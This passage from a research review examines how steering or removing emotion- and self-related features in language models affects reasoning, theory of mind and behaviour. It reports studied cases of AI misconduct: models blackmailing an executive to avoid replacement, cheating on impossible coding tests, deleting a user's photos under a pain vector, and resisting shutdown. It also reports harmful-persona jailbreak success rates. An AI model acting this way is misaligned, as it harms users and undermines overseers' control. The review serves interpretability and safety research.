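| None | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Strengthening (add 5) | 25 | 31 | 6 |
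| Weakening (subtract 5) | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Partial removal (halve it) | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal | −20 | −26 | −6 |

Steering shifts a feature's reading by the same amount on every text, so a later layer can still distinguish frightened text from calm text. Removing the feature eliminates that difference. A model might therefore still recognise danger when steering weakens its fear feature and makes it less fearful, but fail to recognise danger when the feature is removed. Strengthening a feature might also disrupt a model that would work well without it.

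Valence runs from bad to good, so subtracting a valence vector makes neutral text read as unpleasant instead of weakening valence. Pain poses a related problem because it has no clear opposite. When Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted the pain vector, the models wrote both calm and worried statements.

### Steering preferences and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether emotion vectors affect what Claude prefers. They asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They then steered the model with emotion vectors while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale,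 an activity with a 50% chance of being chosen would rise to 77% with the first shift and fall to 15% with the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the original preferences.

They also steered the model in situations that tempt it to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant at a fictional company reads that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers counted how often it resorted to blackmail. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too readily ever to blackmail anyone. In another, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which demanded an impossible speed. It could admit this or cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The steering vectors were 5% as long as the average residual stream:

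| Behaviour | Vector | Weakened | Unsteered | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the coding task | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the coding task | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven such coding tasks, with vectors twice as long, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was weakened and about 70% of the time when it was strengthened. In the coding task in the table, the model with "desperate" strengthened wrote text with no clear sign of emotion, so a developer who looked only for emotional language would have missed the cause.

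These results show that changing the vectors can alter behaviour a great deal, and that weakening some of them improves it. Other results suggest that weakening negative emotions in general would have drawbacks. When the researchers weakened "nervous", blackmail became more common and the model expressed few moral reservations. Weakening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model less inclined to flatter users but harsher towards them. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model with all its negative emotion representations suppressed might fail to recognise situations that deserve concern.

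Strengthening the "angry" feature a little increased blackmail, but strengthening it beyond that reduced blackmail. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to extreme anger disrupting the model's planning. The result is evidence that too much anger can harm planning, but it doesn't show whether planning needs anger.

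### Steering reasoning and planning

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, measured how emotional steering affects ordinary tasks. Their method, E-STEER, uses three scales from psychology: valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). To find the features for each scale, they gave Qwen3-8B the same task with different emotional labels and selected the sparse autoencoder units whose activity changed most. They then shifted the model's layer 17 activity up or down each scale, with settings that could range from −10 to 10, while it worked on logic, programming and mathematics problems.

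Performance usually peaked at a moderate setting and fell towards both extremes. On these problems, the best valence setting was somewhat positive, which improved success by 3.4% on average over no steering. The best arousal setting was +3, which improved it by 4.7%. The best dominance setting depended on how hard the problem was. These gains are relative, so a rise from 57.5% to 60.7% in one check counts as 5.6%.

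They also built an agent out of three modules, which planned a task, judged the plan and carried it out. Its overall success was highest at these settings:

| Scale | Best setting | Relative gain over no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | 16.0% |
| Arousal | +3 | 16.7% |
| Dominance | +3 | 28.0% |

The agent did best with slightly negative valence, whereas positive valence worked better on the single-model problems. Planning was especially sensitive. A valence of −3 increased the share of workable plans by 33.2%, and positive dominance settings produced 79.8% more workable plans than negative ones. The agent's execution of the plans, which was mostly tool use, changed least.

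The changes depended on which units the researchers steered. On the logic problems, accuracy varied across the valence settings by 34.1% of its average when they steered the selected units and by 3.4% when they steered random ones. The trends were similar in a second model, gpt-oss-20B. But random units are a weak comparison, since many may have little influence on how a model writes. Berg and Kaiser used a stronger control in their zone experiment, steering along meaningful directions such as indoor to outdoor and fast to slow. In the five models where valence had a clear effect, these directions had smaller effects.

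Some of the poor scores at the extremes may come from broken output rather than worse reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that negative valence made Qwen3-8B less likely to finish with a readable answer within the length limit, and that gpt-oss-20B became unstable at the most extreme settings. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards anger produced incoherent and profane text, and suggests that this pushed the network into states it had never encountered. Such damage would occur even if the network did not use anger in its reasoning.

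No setting on these curves corresponds to removal, because every setting keeps the valence that the text gives rise to and adds a constant to it, which is zero at the zero setting. The curves show that reasoning and planning are sensitive to activity along these directions, but they do not show whether the model needs the information that the directions carry.

Strengthening a feature can also damage one ability and spare another. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain vector to a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had trained to stop denying that it has feelings. They gave the model a choice between a button that permanently deleted the user's poems and family photos and one that did nothing. It chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain vector, 13% with random vectors of the same length, and 0% without steering. With the pain vector, it still answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly,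 compared with 137 without steering.

The steered model's choice of the harmful button looks more like a failure to follow the question than a new preference for harm. In four similar choices, the researchers asked which button was better to press and, separately, which was worse, and the model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. The effect also needed a particular steering strength. At half that strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended on which button came first. A general knowledge test would not have revealed the problem at the main strength, so tests after a removal need to include decisions as well as facts.

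### Emotional features and theory of mind

*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) is the study most directly about emotion and theory of mind. Chulo and Joshi tested Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 stories in which a character holds a false belief. In a typical story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her noticing. The model has to choose which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. They computed a steering vector from the difference between correct and incorrect answers, and adding it raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%.

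Chulo and Joshi also trained 45 probes to detect mental activities such as questioning an assumption or perceiving an emotion, and counted how many of eleven layers each probe was positive in. With steering, the probe for perceiving emotions was positive in about two more layers, while the probes for questioning and for finding a single best solution were positive in fewer. They conclude that emotional understanding mediates theory of mind in language models.

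The improvement is hard to interpret because the unsteered model did worse than guessing, which would give 50%. It chose the wrong answer about two thirds of the time, perhaps because it reported what was really in the pitcher, so anything that made its answers more random would have raised the score. The paper reports that 217 answers changed from wrong to right. The net gain was 142, so 75 must have changed from right to wrong. Steering therefore changed 32% of the originally wrong answers and 23% of the originally right ones. If it had only replaced some answers with random guesses, these rates would be equal, and random changes at the 23% rate would produce a net gain of 81. The remaining gain of 61 suggests a real but modest shift towards the character's point of view.

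The rise in emotion-related activity could also be a side effect of the steering. Chulo and Joshi steered along a direction for correct belief answers, and the emotion probes only took readings. If $v$ is the belief vector, $s$ its strength and $r$ the direction of a probe, then at the steered layer

$$r \cdot (h + s\,v) = r \cdot h + s\,(r \cdot v)$$

The probe's reading rises whenever $r$ and $v$ overlap, even if no later layer uses emotion to answer the question. They might overlap only because both involve people's inner lives. The probe for generating hypotheses rose by nearly as much as the one for perceiving emotions, but that rise alone doesn't show that the answers depended on generating hypotheses.

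Emotional features could play a role in the steered model without being necessary for inferring beliefs. The unsteered model might do this another way, and other components might compensate if the features were deleted. To test necessity, a researcher would have to remove the emotion directions and compare the effect on belief questions with the effect on factual controls. Repeating the steering with those directions removed would also help, because if the gain remained, emotional features could not have produced it.

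Berg and Kaiser provide better evidence of a causal link, though for a different kind of social prediction. Steering the valence of Maya's visits changed which zone the model expected Maya to choose, and by more than steering the valence of the model's own visits did. Valence therefore contributes to the model's predictions of what other people will do. But it also affected the prediction for Sam, who had never visited either zone and had no reason to prefer one. Berg and Kaiser suggest this may be a failure of theory of mind. Removing valence might remove some correct predictions about Maya as well as the mistaken one about Sam.

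### Removing the pain direction

Tagliabue and colleagues carried out an actual removal in all 25 of their models. They used the 100 conversations from the five categories that had activated the pain direction most: gaslighting, repeated rejection of the model's work, denial that it is a person, insults, and accusations of moral failure. They compared nine conditions:

- the intact model
- removal of the S1 pain vector, from the sentences with a rigid template
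- removal of the S2 pain vector, from the more natural sentences
- removal of both pain vectors
- removal of negative emotion
- removal of fear
- removal of both pain vectors and negative emotion
- removal of both pain vectors and fear
- removal of a random direction

For the main runs, the researchers edited the weights so that nothing in the network could write along the chosen direction. They also tried projecting directions out while the model ran, at one layer, several layers or all of them, and removing a subspace built from the pain vectors of neighbouring layers. The weight edit reduced the reading along a single removed direction to zero at every layer, and removing the subspace reduced it to close to zero. Some of the other methods worked less well. For example, using a different direction at each layer lowered the reading by only about 40%. The researchers therefore place more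 confidence in the weight edit and the subspace removal.

In 24 of the 25 models, no method changed how the model responded to the hostile messages. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model in the study. Before the removal, it answered the hostile messages earnestly and agreed that it has no emotions. Afterward, it sometimes took the same messages as jokes. When told that it thinks and feels nothing, it replied, "That's a good one! I'm glad you're enjoying the humor."

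Removing the S1 vector produced such replies in 6 of 100 conversations, removing S2 in 17, and removing both in 26. They never appeared in the intact model or after removal of fear, negative emotion or a random direction, so they are probably not due to chance. The pain direction apparently helped this model recognise hostility from users. Larger models may have more ways of recognising it, but the experiment did not test that.

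Tagliabue and colleagues conclude little from the lack of change elsewhere. Researchers who study brain damage look for a behaviour that disappears, but these models showed no distress even when intact. They mostly agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no human feelings. If training already keeps any effect of the pain direction out of the text, removing the direction would not visibly change what the model writes.

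Another of their results fits this explanation. They replayed 140 hostile conversations to the trained Qwen 32B without adding any vector, and offered it the button that deletes the user's photos. It never chose that button in 560 choices, although hostile conversations do activate the pain direction. At its natural level, the direction had no visible effect on this choice, so there was nothing for its removal to undo. Strengthening the same vector drastically changed the model's behaviour. A feature can therefore disrupt a model's decisions when strengthened, even if those decisions don't normally depend on it.

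The experiment also measured only replies to hostile messages. It did not test reasoning, planning or instruction-following, so the 24 unchanged models provide no evidence that those abilities would survive.

### Removing valence

We found no study that removes valence from a language model and then tests its reasoning, planning or instruction-following, though one may exist. Dang and Ngo removed four emotions, but only after the last layer, which is too late to affect most of the model's reasoning.

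The closest experiment comes from *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026). The researchers computed directions for four positive and four negative emotions in two small Qwen models. A classifier using only a text's readings along these eight directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time. The researchers then removed the directions at one layer and asked the models themselves to classify the sentiment of 600 tweets.

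The eight emotional directions span seven dimensions, so the control removed seven random dimensions, repeated 50 times with different random choices. The researchers also adjusted how much of the emotional dimensions they removed from each text, so that both removals changed the stream by the same amount wherever possible. Removing the emotional dimensions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

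Deciding whether a tweet is positive is among the tasks most closely tied to valence, so an extra loss of one or two points suggests that the models could still get most of the information they needed from emotional activity that the matched cut left in place or from other directions. Removing a direction computed for sentiment itself did far more damage in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues. An unchanged reasoning score after Khan and colleagues' cut would therefore have been weak evidence that reasoning does not depend on emotional activity.

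Changing a value-laden feature can also improve performance on other tasks. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that many models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water in poor villages at 9.29. Intervening on the direction for moral value made ratings of grammar and price more accurate and did not change ratings of unrelated properties such as the size of animals.

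Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component by subtracting it twice, which turns good into bad but leaves the information in place. They did this because simply removing the component had no reliable effect, even on moral ratings. Their result therefore does not establish what removal would do, but it does show that a feature can interfere with unrelated judgements. If valence interferes with reasoning in the same way, removing it could correct some answers as well as spoil others.

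## What happens when self-related features are changed or removed

Researchers know less about removing self-related features than about removing emotional ones. Most experiments strengthen a self-related feature, keep it within a range, or train a new self-description into the model. The risks also vary with the kind of self-related feature. For example, a model could stop claiming to have a mind and still keep track of what it has done in a task.

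### Claims of having a mind

Developers train chat models to deny that they are conscious, partly because claims of consciousness can reinforce delusions in some users. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so this training might also make models worse at inferring what others think. Kim, Street and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*). They deleted the refusal direction at every layer to approximate models without safety training, then compared these models with the ordinary versions.

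In July the same team extended the experiment in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026). They computed a "consciousness vector" as the difference of means between answers that affirm being conscious and answers that deny it. Adding this vector gave them a third version of each model. All three versions rated themselves and other things from 0 to 10 for mental traits, and 500 Americans had rated the non-human categories:

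| What the models rated | Ordinary model | Refusal direction deleted | Consciousness vector added | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as robots | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Nature, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

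All the ratings except those for humans changed significantly. Religious belief rose too. On a six-point scale of belief in God, the ordinary models averaged 4.58, compared with 4.81 after the deletion and 5.01 with the vector. On a scale from −1 (a firm no) to +1 (a firm yes), belief in life after death averaged −0.73 in the ordinary models and +0.53 in the models with the vector, close to the American public's +0.61. Both changes moved the models' answers to 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom closer to the public's, and the vector moved them 2.6 times as far as the deletion did.

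Suppressing a model's claims about its own mind may therefore also change what it tells people about animals or religion. Kim and colleagues are most concerned about animals. The ordinary models attribute much less of a mind to them than people do, which could affect the models' advice when human and animal interests conflict.

A general tendency to agree might explain part of the pattern, because a vector computed from affirmations minus denials could easily contain a component for saying yes. With the vector added, robots, oceans, chatbots, animals and people all receive ratings between 6.8 and 7.6, as if the models had lost most of the distinctions between them. The models' ratings of the four non-human categories also moved further from people's ratings, with the average gap growing from 0.6 to 3.8 points. In every version, the rating a model gave itself was statistically indistinguishable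 from the one it gave chatbots, so the self-ratings may just reflect how the models rate AI systems in general.

### Whether theory of mind depends on those claims

Both experiments tested theory of mind after deleting the refusal direction. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Test | What it measures | March | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | What characters think about each other's thoughts | +2.38 | −1.43 |
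| HI-ToM | Nested beliefs in stories | −4.17 | +0.17 |
| SimpleToM | Awareness and behaviour of story characters | +0.75 | – |
| MoToMQA, factual part | Facts in the same stories | +3.81 | +1.43 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | +2.11 | 0.00 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the March drop on HI-ToM came close (p = 0.063). The p-value and the size of the drop imply a 95% interval from a loss of about 8.6 points to a gain of 0.2, so this result alone could not rule out a serious loss. The July interval on the same test extends only about two points either way, so the March drop was more likely due to chance or a change in procedure. On MoToMQA, the July results are still consistent with a loss of up to six points. The March experiment also found a significant difference on the hardest MoToMQA questions, which nest six mental states inside one another.

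Even if the HI-ToM drop was real, it runs counter to the original worry, because the score fell when the models' claims to have a mind increased. A developer considering removal wants to know the effect of reducing those claims.

The experiments are evidence about removal only if we treat the version without the refusal direction as the model before its claims were weakened, and the ordinary model as the result. Since the two do about equally well on theory of mind, safety training seems to have weakened the claims without harming that ability. But a fall in the rating from 4.77 to 2.17 does not mean the claims were removed, and adding one vector was enough to raise it to 7.04. The models must still have been able to represent themselves as having minds, and that representation could have contributed to their theory of mind.

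Kim and colleagues also mention that when they began the project, suppressing claims of consciousness made every model they examined worse at theory of mind. This changed as developers released new models, and Kim and colleagues call the change an engineering accomplishment. It suggests that the link between consciousness claims and theory of mind was at least partly avoidable, although newer models may instead have another way to infer mental states.

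The angles between the directions in Llama-3-8B fit this reading. During instruction tuning, the angle between the refusal direction and the direction for attributing minds grew from 100 to 110 degrees, averaged over the layers, so the network had come to represent attributing a mind as somewhat more like unsafe behaviour. The angle between refusal and theory of mind stayed at 86 degrees. By the $c^2$ estimate, deleting the refusal direction would remove about 12% of the squared length of the mind-attribution direction, but only 0.5% of that of the theory-of-mind direction. As with fear and running away, though, a later layer could still compute one feature from the other even if their directions are at right angles.

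A more direct experiment would delete the consciousness vector and the direction for attributing minds, then repeat the theory-of-mind tests. Researchers would need to check the models' internal activity as well as their answers, because models that already deny having a mind might still deny it afterwards. Similarly, Tagliabue and colleagues saw no change in most models' replies when they removed the pain direction.

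### The Assistant character

*The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction for the character that chat models normally play. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as usual, and again in 275 roles such as consultant, bard and ghost. They averaged each model's activity for each role. The axis is the vector $v$, the mean for the model's usual answers minus the mean over all the roles it fully adopted. Transparent and grounded characters lie towards the Assistant end, while enigmatic and dramatic ones lie towards the other.

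To keep a model in character, they set a minimum $\tau$ for the reading along the axis:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the reading $v \cdot h$ is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero, so nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise the reading to $\tau$. This is called activation capping. The best results came from setting $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the recorded readings and applying the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

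Capping was tested on 1,100 requests in which the user tells the model to adopt a harmful persona and then asks for something harmful. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of them succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on tests of instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), mathematics (GSM8K) or emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench), and a few settings slightly improved some of them.

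This is good evidence that developers can stabilise the Assistant with few side effects, but capping is nearly the opposite of removal. Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 10. Capping raises a reading of 4 to 10 and leaves readings of 12 and 15 alone, whereas deletion would set all three to 0. A capped model still represents the Assistant character, and does so more strongly whenever it would otherwise have drifted away.

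Capping would also be expected to have little effect on scores in these tests. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted away when the conversation resembled therapy or the user pressed them about their own nature. Mathematics problems and knowledge questions are more like programming, so capping probably changed little while the models solved them. The researchers also chose the layers and the value of $\tau$ partly by how well the capped models scored on the same four tests, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

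The closest experiment to removing the Assistant persona is steering a model away from it. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered without steering that an Alibaba laboratory had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Attempts to elicit harmful personas succeeded slightly more often, and strong steering lowered the quality of the output.

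Instruction-following seems the ability most at risk from a full removal. Base models steered towards the Assistant end of the axis more often completed sentences about their job with helpful human professions, such as therapist or consultant. The axis therefore contains a helpful, professional manner as well as the information that the speaker is an AI. Deleting it to remove the AI identity might also remove some of that manner.

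A single axis may also combine several features. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B answering as the Assistant, playing a persona and writing a story. After filtering, they found 15 features in three layers that, when strengthened, made the model behave more like the Assistant. Three of these, all in the earliest layer, could bring the full Assistant back in the middle of a role-play. Others only added habits, such as repeatedly offering help. Personas the model played kept much of this Assistant core, while characters in its stories lacked it. Deleting these features might therefore affect role-play as well as ordinary answers, but leave fiction largely unchanged.

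### Self-preservation

*SurvAIval* (2026) defines self-preservation as resisting, postponing or undoing a shutdown, a replacement, a new restriction or retraining, whatever the agent's motive. An agent may resist shutdown without any feature that represents its own survival, so removing such features may not stop the resistance.

*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports the smallest loss of capability so far for a reduction in self-preserving behavior. The study derived a steering vector from responses to koans, the paradoxical riddles of Zen Buddhism, and added it to Gemma-3-27B in a scenario where the model learns that it is about to be shut down and replaced. Blackmail fell by 46 percentage points and MMLU accuracy by 2.4 points. The loss in accuracy is small, but it is several times the average of half a point from deleting the refusal direction in 13 other models.

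The koan vector is structurally separate from the model's representation of self-preservation, and the researchers conclude that it reduces blackmail in some other way. They changed how the model responded to its replacement but may have left that representation as it was, so the 2.4-point loss does not measure the effect of removing self-preservation.

Removing one self-related feature could strengthen another. In the same model, deleting the refusal direction raised the share of answers that affirm self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Suppressing the Assistant identity had a similar effect through a separate mechanism. A developer who removed that identity to make a system less self-like might therefore get one that affirms self-preservation more often.

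It is also unclear how much self-preservation drives the behaviour that worries people. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines the written reasoning of four models in a blackmail scenario. When the models rewrote their reasoning, statements about self-preservation were the easiest kind to eliminate, and eliminating them hardly changed the decision (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan affected the decision more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* traces a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish its task. The resistance vanished when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority. But *SurvAIval*, which covers 15 models, describes clearer instructions as at most a partial remedy.

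If an agent resists shutdown because it is determined to finish a task, deleting features related to its own survival would not stop the resistance. Deleting the features behind that determination might, but the agent needs some determination to carry out long plans. The blackmail results do not establish which motive is responsible, because the features that drive a decision may not appear in the written reasoning.

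### What the model's "I" refers to

The experiments by Hao and Ho, in which models trained to identify with their parameters became much less willing to have them deleted, also covered copies and successors. They trained five self-descriptions into each model: its parameters, the process currently running, its family of models, its goal, or its preferences. Then they proposed shutting the model down, deleting its parameters and giving its work to a replacement. The table shows how often the models approved:

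| What the model identifies with | An identical copy takes over | An unrelated system takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No added self-description | 47% | 58% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of models | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% |

Models that identify with their parameters mostly accept deletion if the same parameters survive elsewhere, but those that identify with the running process almost never do, since that process ends either way. When models could configure their own successor, those without an added self-description made it their continuation 4% of the time, compared with 43% to 48% for those whose self-description identified them with their family, goal or preferences.

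These were multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the results may not carry over to what an agent does in practice. They still suggest that removing a self-description would change decisions about shutdown, copying and succession. It would probably not make those decisions neutral, because even the models without an added self-description treated an identical copy as the same individual in fewer than 1% of their answers.

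Training a model on answers with the reasoning left blank makes it reason worse, so Hao and Ho had each model write reasoning for its own training examples. Without that step, a researcher who retrained a model's self-description could see its reasoning decline and wrongly conclude that reasoning depends on the self.

### Noticing a change in its own activity

The best-understood form of introspection in language models is rather artificial. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a vector for a concept such as bread to the model's residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The prompt is the same with or without the vector, so a correct answer has to depend on the model's internal activity. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials with the vector and in none without it.

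Researchers traced a model's reports of injected concepts to two groups of features. "Gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "No". When a concept is injected, many "evidence carriers" in earlier layers become more active and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes". Resetting the most important gates to their normal values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers told the model that there was an injected concept, its ability to name the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This suggests that noticing a change and identifying it are largely separate abilities.

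Disabling the evidence carriers is harder because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Removing the top few had little effect on detection. A developer could prevent most reports of internal changes by acting on a small number of gates, but the information behind the reports would remain in the network.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention heads that help models detect and locate an injected concept. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in the text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three models from different families found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether it reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers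 restored the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads still supplied a position.

Removing whole attention layers hardly affected detection in Gemma 3 27B, so the studies seem to disagree. But naming a position requires attention, because only attention can move information from that position to the end of the prompt. The mechanism may therefore depend on what the model is asked, and if so, there is no single introspection component to delete.

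Comparing models at different stages of training can help show what would be lost by removing self-related features. The base version of Gemma 3 27B could not detect injected thoughts; it reported them as often without an injection as with one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published versions from each stage of training, and the ability appeared only when the model was trained to prefer some answers over others. Anything the base models could already do, such as continuing a story or an argument, cannot have depended on this ability. Instruction-following may depend on it, because models acquire much of that skill during the same later stages.

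The individual components may still have other uses. Thirty-two heads are about 3% to 4% of all the heads in these models, and a head that controls reports of an injected concept could have a quite different function on ordinary text. It is still unknown whether disabling these heads or gate features impairs reasoning or planning.

A model's denials are also poor evidence that the mechanism is gone. When a concept was injected more weakly, Gemma 3 27B detected it 10.8% of the time. Deleting the model's refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Training the model to deny having thoughts had apparently hidden this ability.

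### Knowing what it does not know

Models don't have to notice injected vectors in ordinary use. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested a more practical kind of self-knowledge with a game about objects in containers. Players enter and leave a room while others move the objects. At the end of each round, a player has to name what is in one container to earn a point. Before that, the model can ask or tell another player something, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point.

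If the model's character has left the room and others have stayed behind, an object may have moved, so the model should ask its teammate. If it saw the final placement, it should pass. A matching task tests whether the model tells a teammate who has missed a change. Ackerman tested 28 models, then ran two further versions with a smaller group of capable ones. These are that group's average scores when the models had to answer without reasoning first:

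| Version of the task | The model's own knowledge | The teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action in the standard game | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Choose an action from a list of what each player knows | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Answer a question about who knows what | 61.5% | 95.0% |

In the standard game, the models scored barely above 50% on their own knowledge, and always choosing the same action would score 50%. They could apply the rules, because they did well once the prompt listed what each player knew. They struggled to infer from the story that they might have missed something.

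Self-knowledge scores also correlated with no other task among models that answered directly, but nearly all of those scores were close to chance and differed mainly through luck, which would hide any correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 provides stronger evidence. It correctly answered 98.3% of the questions about what its teammate knew but only 52.5% of those about what it knew itself, so this kind of theory of mind evidently does not require an equally good model of oneself.

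When the models could reason in writing before answering, the separation was much less clear. Several recent models reached human level on self-knowledge, and the best were nearly perfect on every task. Success was more common when the reasoning referred to the player as "I" than as "you", although traces that used "I" too often tended to repeat the claim that the model knew the answer. A self-related feature might therefore matter little for quick answers and more for extended reasoning. The game can't establish this, because the "self" in it is a character in a room, and Ackerman did not change any features.

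In an earlier study, *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the internal activity behind several abilities that they group under a broad definition of self-consciousness. These include planning, beliefs and "known unknowns", which means recognising that a question has no available answer. For example, one question gives the weight of paper that some friends recycled and asks how long it took them. The researchers shifted the output of attention heads from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. Small shifts sometimes helped with known unknowns, but strong ones damaged most models, and Mistral-Nemo's scores on beliefs and intentions sometimes fell to zero. Llama 3.1 70B was the most stable of the three models tested. Since even a shift towards right answers can ruin performance, the damage reflects the size of the change at least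 as much as any dependence on self-knowledge.

### Which long tasks need self-knowledge

Ackerman's game suggests that a written record can replace much of what a model would otherwise have to work out about itself. Long tasks differ in whether such a record exists:

| Task | What the model has to track | Whether a written record is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A long mathematical proof | Which steps it has finished | Usually, because the steps are in the text |
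| Changing a program over many hours | Which files it has read, and whether anyone has edited them since | Only if the record includes other people's edits |
| Work shared with other agents | Which promises and changes were its own | Yes, if each entry names who made it |
| Research on an unfamiliar subject | Which facts it knows and which it should look up | No, because its own uncertainty is not in the text |
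| Work that continues after earlier text has been cut | What it did in the missing part | Only if somebody kept a summary |

Removing self-related features should harm work on proofs least. Research is most at risk, because a model that can't tell what it knows from what it is guessing will look up too much or too little. In shared work, a model needs to recognize its own name in the record. Deleting the features for its name or role might prevent this, so that the model treats its own promises as someone else's. A developer could guard against this by stating in every prompt which entries belong to the model.

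Switching off a small set of features can also make a model correct its mistakes less often, as it did in the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. A short test may barely detect this loss because most answers need no correction, but the uncorrected errors add up over a long task. If a removal added a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step, and any such error ruined the result, a hundred-step task that had always succeeded would succeed only about 37% of the time. Researchers should test an edited model on whole tasks of realistic length, once with a full record of its actions and once without. If its performance drops only without the record, the model has probably lost track of what it has done, and better notes could make up for much of the loss.

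## Which shared machinery reasoning, planning and social inference need

The experiments described so far start from a feature and test what its removal damages. Researchers can also start from an ability, find the parts of the network it needs, and check whether those parts handle emotion or the self. If reasoning and theory of mind depend on one small mechanism, and that mechanism needs emotional features, removing those features would risk damaging both abilities. The best candidate for such a mechanism is a set of representations that researchers at Anthropic described in July 2026.

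### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that the model could put into words if a question called for them. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would alter the stream near the end of the network. They average this effect over a thousand passages:

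$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the token where the change happens and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over many passages filters out directions that promote the word in only one passage.

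About 25 of these vectors are typically noticeably active at once. The *J-space* is the part of the network's activity that a small number of them can account for. It never explains more than 10% of the variance, and it has meaningful content only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way up the network.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. In that theory, the brain's specialised processes work mostly in isolation, but a small amount of information reaches a shared workspace that many of them can read.

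### How silent reasoning uses the J-space

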